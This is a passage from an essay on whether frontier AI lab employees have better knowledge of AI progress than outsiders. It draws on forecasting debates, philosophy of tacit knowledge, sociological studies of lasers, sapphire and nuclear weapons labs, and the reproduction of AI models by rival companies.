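# Do frontier lab employees know more about AI progress than outsiders can?

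## What insiders claim to know, and what would count as knowing it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their employees often say that outsiders cannot grasp how fast AI is advancing. Critics answer that the employees are guessing like everyone else and have a financial stake in the guess. The dispute matters because legislators, journalists and investors have to decide how much to believe statements about models they cannot inspect.

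Here, an insider is a technical employee of a frontier lab, and an outsider is anyone without an employee's access, including well-connected independent researchers. Executives need a separate label because they raise money and speak for the company, and many no longer do research. Much of the writing on the subject doesn't distinguish executives from technical staff, which causes some of the disagreement.

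### Three positions

The best-known statement of the insiders' case is *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a 165-page essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). Aschenbrenner wrote that "perhaps a few hundred" people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. The claim spread well beyond that group, and Axios (2024) included a version of it as the last of ten points in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*.

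Aschenbrenner trusted these people because of their record. He wrote that others had derided them as crazy, but that they "trusted the trendlines" and so correctly predicted the advances of the preceding few years. One trendline was the growth of computing power for training, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. The other was the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which he put at about the same rate. Together, they increase effective computing power tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He added a rougher allowance for "unhobbling", the gains from turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

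But Aschenbrenner says in a note at the foot of the essay that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". Gossip aside, then, he did not claim to hold facts that outsiders lacked. He claimed that his few hundred people were willing to believe a trend line that anyone can extend. That is a claim about judgement, and some people in Boston or Beijing probably have that judgement too.

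Six months later, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor (2024) took the opposite position in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, asking journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders on the future of technology, and especially on its effects on society. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models, and industry figures who had promised years more of "scaling" (larger models, more data, more computing power) began to say that the field needed something new. Narayanan and his colleagues took this reversal as evidence that insiders cannot reliably predict the future. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, called the essay the most insightful on AI in a long time.

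As an example of insiders' track record, they cite self-driving cars, about which industry leaders were too optimistic for most of a decade. They say that academia has as much technical expertise as industry, and that the crude extrapolation behind most AI forecasts requires little of it. Business and social factors, which technical people tend to neglect, matter at least as much in their view. They grant that companies hold private information, such as the performance of unreleased models. But because so many developers are close to the state of the art, they think this puts insiders "at most a few months" ahead, which is little in a three-year forecast. They say that whistleblowers revealed new facts about OpenAI's internal processes, but that most of what these people believed about the safety of the models was the same speculation as everyone else's. Insiders can also have financial incentives.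 Ilya Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while he was at OpenAI, which needed capital for it, and to play it down once he ran a start-up with far less capital.

These reasons vary in strength. Self-driving cars are a single case, and the essay's example concerns industry leaders, whose beliefs may have differed from their engineers'. Narayanan and colleagues say that a systematic analysis of ten years of insider predictions would be interesting, so they had not measured the track record they appeal to. The essay gives no count or comparison to support its remark about academia, and interviews with lab and academic researchers are better evidence of whether the two groups see things differently. The argument from money is a sound reason for caution, but fundraising could explain Sutskever's praise of scaling as easily as his doubts about it, so the argument cannot show which statement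 was true.

Capabilities have risen fast since December 2024, which counts against anyone who read the essay as a forecast of stagnation, and rather less against its authors. They called it premature to declare scaling dead, and they expected quick short-term gains from "inference scaling", which means letting a model use more computation on each answer. They noted that models trained to reason before answering did badly as agents then. On CORE-Bench, their own test of reproducing the code behind research papers, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-mini scored 24 percent and one built on the ordinary model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38 percent. They thought the causes looked fairly straightforward to fix, and coding agents are now ordinary commercial products. They were more doubtful about the long run, but they judged the near term well from public evidence, without an employee's access.

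Kannegieter (2024), another outsider, asked for the right kind of evidence but got the forecast wrong. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, his August 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, he argued that if the labs had secret breakthroughs they should publish them for scrutiny, and that until then readers should treat the gaps in Aschenbrenner's argument as gaps. But he also wrote that language models cannot reason, citing a best score of 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles where people average 84. He quoted Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, saying that the models behind closed doors were "not that far ahead" of the free ones. Her remark turned out to be a poor guide to what OpenAI had, because the next month it released o1, a reasoning model it had been keeping secret. Models have long since passed the limits on reasoning and arithmetic that Kannegieter listed.

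A third view is that insiders have a real but small lead. Buck Shlegeris (2026), in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, writes as a safety researcher outside the companies who talks to their staff all the time. His median guess is that seeing the news 2.5 months early would be as useful to him as having an employee's access. An outsider without his contacts would presumably need to see further ahead. He also expects the lead to grow if one company pulls ahead and has less reason to release its best models.

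Shlegeris and the three sceptics, then, nearly agree on how large a lead insiders have in private facts, and Aschenbrenner disclaims most of that lead. They disagree about how much a few months' lead matters and whether closeness to the work gives people anything besides facts.

### Four things a person might know

"AI progress" covers at least four different things, and someone well placed to know about one can be badly placed to know about another.

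- What current models can do. Can this model find the fault in this program? Anyone with access can try. Insiders are ahead only on models in internal deployment, meaning models that the company uses itself before release or without any release.
- What the next models will do. The staff who train them see early results, while outsiders have to extrapolate from the last release.
- How fast research is going. Does a given experiment take half as long as it did a year ago? The records sit inside the company, though somebody still has to read them correctly.
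- Where it all leads in five or ten years. The answer depends on research, and also on investors, power stations, courts, voters and customers.

A head start of a few months helps less with longer forecasts. If an insider learns everything three months early, that covers three quarters of the wait for a model due in four months, but only a twelfth of a three-year forecast, which was Narayanan and colleagues' point. This arithmetic is crude because it treats all months as equal. Shlegeris notes that two months will bring far more news if progress speeds up, and a single unpublished result about a training method could in principle shift a long forecast more than a year of ordinary releases would.

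The common mistake is to trust insiders on one of these subjects because they are reliable on another. An engineer who has spent weeks with an unreleased model is an excellent source on what it can do. But the engineer's forecast of when AGI will arrive rests on assumptions about chips, capital and politics, and experience with the model helps very little with those. Aschenbrenner's forecasts seem to show roughly this difference. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the forecasts that had dates attached, Dubach found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

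### Where an advantage could come from

If an insider does know more than outsiders about AI progress, the reason might be private information, meaning facts the company could write down and publish but keeps secret, such as an unreleased model's test scores. Publishing them would immediately end the insider's advantage.

Insiders can also use a model before its release. A month of giving it real work gives them a feel for where it fails, which they couldn't get from a report of its scores or any other document. This advantage is temporary, because outsiders can do the same once the company releases the model.

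Insiders may also have tacit knowledge, which people use but haven't put into words, or can't, and which passes mainly through contact and practice. They might also draw sounder conclusions from the same facts, because labs hire able people or because the work trains them. But insiders' judgement can also be worse. Narayanan and colleagues think it is, and describe insiders as living in a bubble and consuming the hype that they sell.

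People who say you have to be there to understand are usually appealing to tacit knowledge, whether or not they use the term. It is also the easiest of the four to claim without evidence, because the person claiming it can say that it cannot be put into words.

### Knowing more than one can say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, a cyclist may not know how he keeps his balance, or may be entirely wrong about it, and still be able to ride.

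Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of the whole he attends to, such as a cricket stroke or a face in a crowd, and subsidiary awareness of the particulars he relies on to do so, such as the grip on the bat or the set of the eyes. He cannot be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, so a batsman who looks at his bat misplays the stroke. This is why skilled people can say so little when asked to spell out the details, and why trying to do so can spoil their performance.

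People can recognise a face without being able to describe fully what they recognise. In Polanyi's time, the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the picture was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about. Medical diagnosis is closer to the case of lab researchers. Students can learn the symptoms of diseases from a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside, which he held they could do only by practising under a teacher. If lab researchers have tacit knowledge of their models, much of it is probably of this sort, such as a sense that a training run is going wrong before anyone can say why.

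A skilled person can hold a wrong theory of his own skill, so success at training models does not show that the trainer is right about why models improve or where they will be in 2035. But knowledge that nobody can state can still be tested by looking at what people expect. Polanyi describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables preceded a shock, they named the wrong ones.

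Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied since the early 1970s how scientists pass on what they know. He thought Polanyi's term covered too much, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Collins later wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Either someone is keeping it secret, or the person who knows it does not realise that the learner needs it and so never mentions it. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences", as when a cook writes out a recipe for a friend and forgets to say that her oven runs hot. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. A native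 speaker hears at once that a phrase is too stiff for a birthday card but could not state the rule, and would have to keep listening to other speakers for that judgement to stay accurate.

Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. He also observes that the three usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them, because people acquire each kind by spending time with someone who has it. So a newcomer to a lab may truthfully report that no amount of reading had prepared her for the work, and still be unable to say whether the lab has a deep craft or a long list of things nobody had bothered to write down.

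Collins's relational class includes company secrets, but the people who keep them could write them down, so it makes more sense to count them as private information. Mismatched saliences are harder to classify. A law that compels disclosure would miss them, since no one inside the company knows there is anything to disclose.

### Doing the work and talking about it

If some of what insiders know is tacit, outsiders need some kind of contact to learn it. How much they need depends on whether they have to do the work themselves. *Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) starts from sociologists' own experience of this question in studying scientists, and distinguishes two levels of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough to contribute to the science, while interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do and to analyse their field.

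Collins and Evans (2015) later made the second idea bolder in *Expertise Revisited I*. They argue that a person can come to understand a practice completely through immersion in practitioners' talk, and can then make technical judgements as good as theirs, but cannot learn to do the practice itself this way. A review in American Scientist described this as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". The standard example is Collins himself, who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and found himself in the kind of technical arguments they had with one another. The strongest version of the claim, offered as a conjecture that may be wrong, is that no test in words alone could tell such a person from a practitioner.

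The line between contributory and interactional expertise is not sharp. Contributory experts normally have interactional expertise too, and Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit in *Expertise revisited II* that they still cannot classify peer reviewers, who mostly judge by talking and reading but clearly contribute. The distinction is still useful for AI. Training a frontier model takes contributory expertise, but judging how good the next one will be may take only interactional expertise, which an outsider could acquire through long conversation without joining a lab.

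Executives fit neither description neatly. Collins and Evans credited the managers of large physics projects with "referred" expertise. These managers had once contributed to some related science, so they knew what contributing involves, and they learned the rest by talking to their specialists. One scientist complained that after two years his project manager still did not know what the work really meant. A lab's chief executive may therefore be well informed about the research and still be reporting it second-hand.

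One finding from the same paper seems at odds with the insiders' case. Scientists at the core of a dispute are slow to become certain because they keep hearing their colleagues' counter-arguments. Scientists one step removed, who know the dispute only from digests and conversation, are more certain. Collins and Evans sum this up as "distance lends enchantment". By that pattern, the people who train frontier models should be more hesitant than their admirers, but Aschenbrenner's few hundred do not sound hesitant. AI may be an exception. A more mundane explanation is that specialists in training models belong to the core on questions about training, but are in the same position as the general public on what AI will have done to the economy or the balance of power in ten years.

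### A test for claims to inside knowledge

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to reasonably prefer one expert to another without becoming an expert: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials from third parties, interests and biases, and track record. It also separates esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which the novice can check now or later. A lab's claim that its new training method generalises better is esoteric to nearly everyone, while a prediction that its next model will solve fifty specified problems by March is exoteric, because anyone with the answers can check it when March comes.

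Agreement among experts looks impressive and can be worth almost nothing. Suppose one insider, X, believes some hypothesis H, for instance that AGI will arrive by a certain year. A listener who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on H by how much likelier X is to believe it if it is true than if it is false. If a colleague, Y, believes H as well, the listener multiplies again, by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true})}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})}$$

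If Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether hypothesis H is true or false, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence for H, and neither would the agreement of a hundred more colleagues like Y. Goldman requires only that Y be somewhat more likely to agree with X when X is right, not that Y be fully independent. The weight of a few hundred like-minded people in San Francisco therefore depends on how many reached the view through their own experiments and how many picked it up from colleagues.

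That leaves performance, which we can test by asking whether the insider does better than an outsider on a question that somebody can check, and whether any advantage remains once the company has published the private facts.

To test the first part, the insider and the outsider have to answer the same question on the same date, before anyone knows the result. The outsider should be well informed, since beating a poorly informed one proves little. Insiders who claim tacit knowledge are not exempt, because people can pass this test without being able to say what they know, as the subjects in the shock experiment would have.

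The second part identifies where an advantage comes from. If the advantage disappears when the insiders' information is published, it came from private information, which a disclosure rule could make available to everyone. If it survives, the outsider gets the same model for the same number of weeks. If the gap then closes, it came from hands-on use. Any remaining gap comes from tacit knowledge or better judgement. Long contact with insiders should narrow a gap in tacit knowledge, though it might also pass on their blind spots.

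Real evidence seldom comes in such clean steps. Nobody can yet run even the first part for forecasts about dates many years away. The closest substitute is the insider's record on shorter-term questions of the same kind.

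## Field studies of laboratories: lasers, sapphire and nuclear weapons

Most of the evidence that know-how can stay inside a laboratory comes from sociologists who visited laboratories and asked how scientists there had learned to do what others couldn't. The main studies deal with a laser, a crystal, nuclear weapons and, more recently, experiments in psychology. None is about AI, but they are relevant to the dispute over AI because people who tell outsiders "you have to be there" assume that AI labs resemble the laboratories in these studies.

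### A laser that nobody built from the papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. It ran at full atmospheric pressure, while other groups had reached only about half that. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days. The laser suits a study of how practical knowledge spreads, because anyone can tell whether it works.

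*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces the laser's spread from North America to Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no groups he had missed. Two of the seven belonged to the government and five were university departments. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

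Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had dealt directly with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a time. Learning from a go-between did not help. On two occasions scientists told him of failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. One British group, which entered the field too late for his sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It failed, and they gave up because they could not explain why.

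Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. No laboratory refused visitors outright, but some hosts answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A visitor who didn't know what mattered wouldn't ask about it.

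But the laboratories with working lasers did not fully know what they were doing right either. At one point they thought the transformer's inductance, an electrical property, was insignificant. A Canadian scientist realised that another laboratory's success depended on it, and he told Collins that he could see this only because of his previous experience.

Laser builders could also believe that something mattered when it didn't. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible, and Collins estimates that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

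Collins admits that he picked a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so scientists had not absorbed its craft during their training, and the work was experimental, so the craft was easy to see. Two details in his footnotes also limit what the study shows. The British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, so a good outsider could get close by independent work. By the time he wrote, somebody had also published an unusually full set of instructions, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university was trying to build a laser from it, though its first step was to phone the authors and check the tolerances. So the study shows that the documents available to the scientists he studied were not enough to build the laser, but it doesn't rule out that a fuller document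 could be.

### Twenty years to repeat one measurement

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes know-how that took much longer to spread. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly it stops ringing after being struck. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had been reporting values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

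The method is easy to describe. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the ringing fades. If energy leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, the reading is too low, so most of the skill lies in preventing leaks.

In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece and worked with them for 90 hours in a week. In mid-June they measured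 a Q of over 100 million. A Glasgow scientist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins, who watched some of the experiments at Glasgow that summer, could identify fairly exactly what knowledge had passed between the two groups. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. He also used a very short thread, while they had used a long one. The Russians had published a diagram showing a short thread, but a reader could easily take it as schematic.

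Grease on the thread also mattered, and Checkhov sometimes supplied it by running the thread behind his ear. This worked for only some of the Glasgow group, and their notebooks began to record whose grease was on each thread. Above all, the group learned patience. They had been inclined to believe a value of Q if several runs in a morning produced it, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days.

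Based on this case, Collins listed five reasons why knowledge may fail to pass from one scientist to another. The list predates his 2010 division into relational, somatic and collective knowledge, and is more detailed. His account of how each kind of knowledge becomes routine suggests what a disclosure rule could do, though he was not writing about such rules.

| Kind of knowledge | Why it fails to pass | Example from the sapphire work | Would disclosure cure it? |
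|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it secret, or the journal has no room for it | How far to pump down the chamber in trial runs | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The holder doesn't realise the learner needs it, and the learner doesn't know to ask | The very short thread | Only once somebody notices the gap, usually by watching the other work |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, but pointing or demonstrating can | How much grease is enough | Not in writing, but a demonstration would |
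| Unrecognised | The holder does something important without knowing that it is important | Details of the thread and clamp that neither group had thought about | Not until research shows what matters |
| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak grammatically | None | No, it takes long immersion |

Collins's categories overlap. He thinks the vacuum and the length of the thread could count as either concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, and he puts the grease under three headings. But he found no uncognised knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the language of physics. AI researchers at a frontier lab and at a good university similarly share a technical language, which legislators and journalists know less well. Any gap between the two groups of researchers is therefore probably mostly of the kinds that publication,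 questions or a visit can close.

Requiring companies to publish would therefore reveal concealed knowledge but little else on the list. A visit could also pass on the mismatched and ostensive kinds.

Collins suggests that scientists also publish how hard their work was, which would take little effort. He imagines a group reporting that its first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and that an experienced team still needs around seven attempts for each new sample. Other groups would then know how long to persist before deciding that the result was false. An AI lab could report its failed training runs in the same way without explaining how it fixed them.

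After a few days in Moscow, before they had learned the skill, the Glasgow group also became sure that the Russian results were right, although they had never seen a high reading. The leader of the group said that occasionally "you meet somebody and you just know". He was right about the results, and without that confidence the group might have given up. But their confidence came largely from watching a careful man at work, and careful people are sometimes wrong. A visitor who leaves an AI lab convinced that AGI is near may have been convinced in the same way.

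### When nobody knows the right result

The laser builders always knew what success looked like. The sapphire groups nearly did, because mistakes in that experiment tend to make the Q too low, so a high reading was unlikely to be an accident. Scientists lose this check when they disagree about whether an effect exists. They need a competent experiment to find out, but they usually judge competence by whether the experiment gives the right result, which is what they are arguing about. Each side will then say that the experiments contradicting its view were badly done.

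Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. He argues that more experiments alone cannot break it, and that scientists end such disputes through negotiation, in which reputation and trust count as well as data. Even the sapphire work came close to it at one point. When the Glasgow group failed with their piece of sapphire, the expert replied that something was wrong with the piece. Collins remarks that in a dispute about the paranormal, people would take such an exchange as close to disproof. The Glasgow group accepted the explanation because they trusted Checkhov.

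Some questions about AI are like the laser. If a model produces a proof that a computer can check, it doesn't matter who was using the model. Other questions, such as whether a model understands what it is doing or how close it is to AGI, are open to the regress. When an outsider tests a model and finds it weak, an insider can answer that the outsider doesn't know how to use it. If the task has a checkable answer, the insider can settle the point by getting the model to do the task. Otherwise, each will judge the other's skill by whether the other reached the right opinion of the model.

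Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, looked at how scientists deal with the problem now. They followed 16 projects in psychology and neighbouring fields that Dutch public funders had paid to repeat well-known studies. They interviewed all 16 project leaders and about twenty of their colleagues, and watched the work in six of the projects.

Many of the researchers expected to follow a set of instructions, and one said there was no room for creativity because everything went "by the book". But they found the instructions unclear and had to ask the original authors. One researcher praised the detail in the paper she was replicating, but said her team could not have redone the analysis without talking to its authors. In another project, a research assistant had to learn to be cold enough to put participants under stress, which she did by copying her supervisor.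 The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants, so that they knew how it felt. Even protocols written to be fully open sometimes needed a video call to explain them.

The psychologists also had a partial answer to the regress. Before collecting data, they "pre-registered" their plans by recording what they would do and which results would count as a successful replication. Many of the arguments therefore took place before anyone knew who would benefit from them. In one project, the original study had reported that 98 percent of participants behaved as predicted. The team argued about whether 75 or 50 percent would be enough to count as a replication, and settled on 75.

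Pre-registration did not end every dispute. In one project run across several laboratories, the results met the criteria in most places but not all. The team agreed on the data but argued at length over how to describe the outcome, because some members had decided that the criteria were too strict. Other teams ran extra analyses when the effect failed to appear, to see whether it appeared under particular conditions. When a replication failed, the researchers rarely drew a conclusion about the theory behind the original study.

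The agreement with Collins on tacit knowledge is a little weaker than it looks, because Brenninkmeijer and colleagues chose the material most relevant to his ideas for the article. Their findings on pre-registration are more useful for judging AI labs. An insider and an outsider who agree beforehand on what would prove each forecast right should still expect to argue a bit about the wording afterwards.

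### Weapons designers and their computer codes

Nuclear weapons laboratories resemble frontier AI labs more closely than university physics does. They are secretive, they employ a few people with rare experience, and they depend on very large computers. Chapter 10 of MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, reprints a study that he and Graham Spinardi published in 1995. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff, mostly from the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. They kept to unclassified matters and asked about the design process rather than the designs.

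By then, weapons designers used programs, which they called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines. But the interviewees described the codes as approximations that left out important physics, and said they relied on experience to know which parts to trust. They considered a prediction of explosive yield "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured figure. One designer had tried to put all of this judgement into a classified textbook and couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

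New designers learned by working beside senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals. Interviewees said a physicist with the right background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

The weapons designers had a reason to talk up their own judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that computer codes could not replace experience was an argument for continuing to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem themselves. They reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who had a professional reason to defend the codes, denied the role of judgement. That is a fair answer, but the evidence is still testimony. MacKenzie and Spinardi had no experiment comparing predictions made from the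 same codes by designers with and without long experience.

Their other evidence comes from the history of national programmes. The Soviet team received a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and tested a copy in 1949, taking slightly longer than the original project had. If documents were enough, copying the bomb should have been much faster than inventing it. The team's leader initially asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

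Britain had an advantage because more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped to write a manual from memory. Its bomb project still took five years, and the team had to abandon its plan to copy the American design exactly. American officials said that Pakistan later received a proven design from China and needed several years to master it.

The dates are hard to interpret because these countries had different resources and each also had to produce its own nuclear material, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, and they acknowledge, against their own case, that the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, mostly with little or no personal help from an earlier team. Livermore's first two tests failed even though its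 cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but this was partly because it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. So programmes without their predecessors' tacit knowledge could recreate it, in roughly the time it had taken originally.

Later nuclear weapons programs also knew that a bomb could be built, which the Americans had not known when they started. The British test of 1952 encouraged France, and the Chinese test of 1964 encouraged other developing countries. A public success gives away the important secret that the goal is achievable, and the same must be true when an AI lab demonstrates a new ability without explaining how it got there.

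### Three physicists without a weapons designer

Livermore ran something close to a controlled test of how much insiders know that outsiders cannot work out. It called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be the next, or "nth", to get nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has released records of the experiment.

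In the spring of 1964 the laboratory assigned two physicists with new PhDs and no weapons experience to design a credible nuclear weapon from open literature. A third joined them in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. They had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might give something away. This was a good control, because it blocked the main way the physicists could have learned from weapons designers, if designers' knowledge passes mainly through contact.

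The group finished after about three years, with three person-years of work. A State Department notice from the time called the design workable. A Livermore weapons designer told the physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", but only after they had finished briefing officials around the country.

The result is evidence against the idea that only people trained by insiders can understand a secret technology. But the physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of publications that the wartime scientists had lacked. They were also unusually able. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and did not think that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

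The physicists were also not completely isolated. According to the records, they noticed possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the literature. According to *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), an article in the magazine Nautilus, they could also describe in writing any test they wanted to run, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back. If so, they had no teachers but could check their ideas with experts, which is a large advantage over an outsider who can only read published work.

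Nautilus concludes that nuclear material, not know-how, was the limiting factor for countries that wanted a bomb. That goes too far, because nobody built the device designed in the experiment, and the Soviet and British teams had met most of their trouble in engineering and production. The experiment and the histories of those teams are compatible if outsiders can work out a design on paper but still have years of difficulty building it.

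Judging AI progress doesn't require the ability to train a frontier model, so the experiment may be the better guide to it. Three able outsiders did well at the narrower task of understanding the technology without working beside an expert. But they took three years to do it, on a problem that others had solved two decades earlier. People who follow AI from outside have less time, and they want to know about problems that may not have been solved yet.

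### From know-how to forecasts

Even if AI labs have this kind of know-how, it does not necessarily make their staff good forecasters. The sociologists did not ask scientists for forecasts and score them, so their studies cannot show whether it does. The studies mention some predictions in passing, and several were bad.

The builders of the first TEA laser went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work. Later builders could make an improved version without understanding it. One scientist told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Someone in that position can build a working laser but has little basis for predicting how much lasers will improve in five years.

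At Los Alamos, by contrast, physicists underestimated the work needed. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory, that autumn, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the design would be easy once somebody had produced the fissile material.

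These were some of the best physicists in the world, and they were right where their theory applied. For example, they predicted that the bomb would be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical explosive. But they misjudged how much work it would take, most of which turned out to be engineering of a kind they had never done.

Experience should still help with some forecasts. The Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov how long a good measurement takes, and an engineer who has supervised twenty training runs can probably estimate the next one. But these are kinds of work that somebody has done before, and the speed of progress at the frontier of a field often depends on steps that nobody has taken yet.

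Expert judgement can also deteriorate when nothing corrects it. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues came to trust the codes more in those years, especially as some senior people left. One recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. AI researchers find out fairly quickly whether a training run has worked, which should keep their judgement of training runs sound, but they get no such quick feedback on their beliefs about AI in ten years' time, however close they are to the work.

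## Reproducing AI models from outside: how much know-how stays in the labs

AI companies unintentionally repeat the test that Collins found among the laser builders. One company releases a model but publishes little about its methods, and its rivals try to build something as good. If matching the model required tacit knowledge, rivals who had never worked with its builders should fail or need many years, as the sapphire groups did. In recent years, rivals have usually needed less than a year. But they can also catch up without learning the skill, so their speed isn't clear evidence that tacit knowledge is unimportant.

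Most of the outsiders in this test are companies with thousands of chips, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) in China. They are outsiders to the lab whose models they are trying to reproduce, but they know far more about AI than a legislator or journalist does.

### Where unwritten skill could lie

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, or fragment of a word, in trillions of tokens of text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Unwritten skill could matter at several stages.

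One kind of know-how is rescuing a training run that goes wrong. A model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, should fall fairly steadily, but sometimes it shoots up and doesn't come back down. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, an attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and published the team's logbook with it. During about two months of training on 992 chips, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the loss shot up and stayed high, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and resumed training with smaller adjustments at each step. They learned which internal measurements showed that a saved copy was healthy enough to restart from. At one point they switched to a different training algorithm, saw progress stall, and switched back.

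That looks very much like craft, and three years later some of it had become a written rule. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot traced one kind of instability to scores inside the model that grew too large. It fixed this by automatically shrinking the responsible weights whenever a score passed a fixed limit, and then trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists this method among several published ones. Some frontier lab may have found a similar remedy earlier and kept it secret, but anyone who reads the report can now use Moonshot's.

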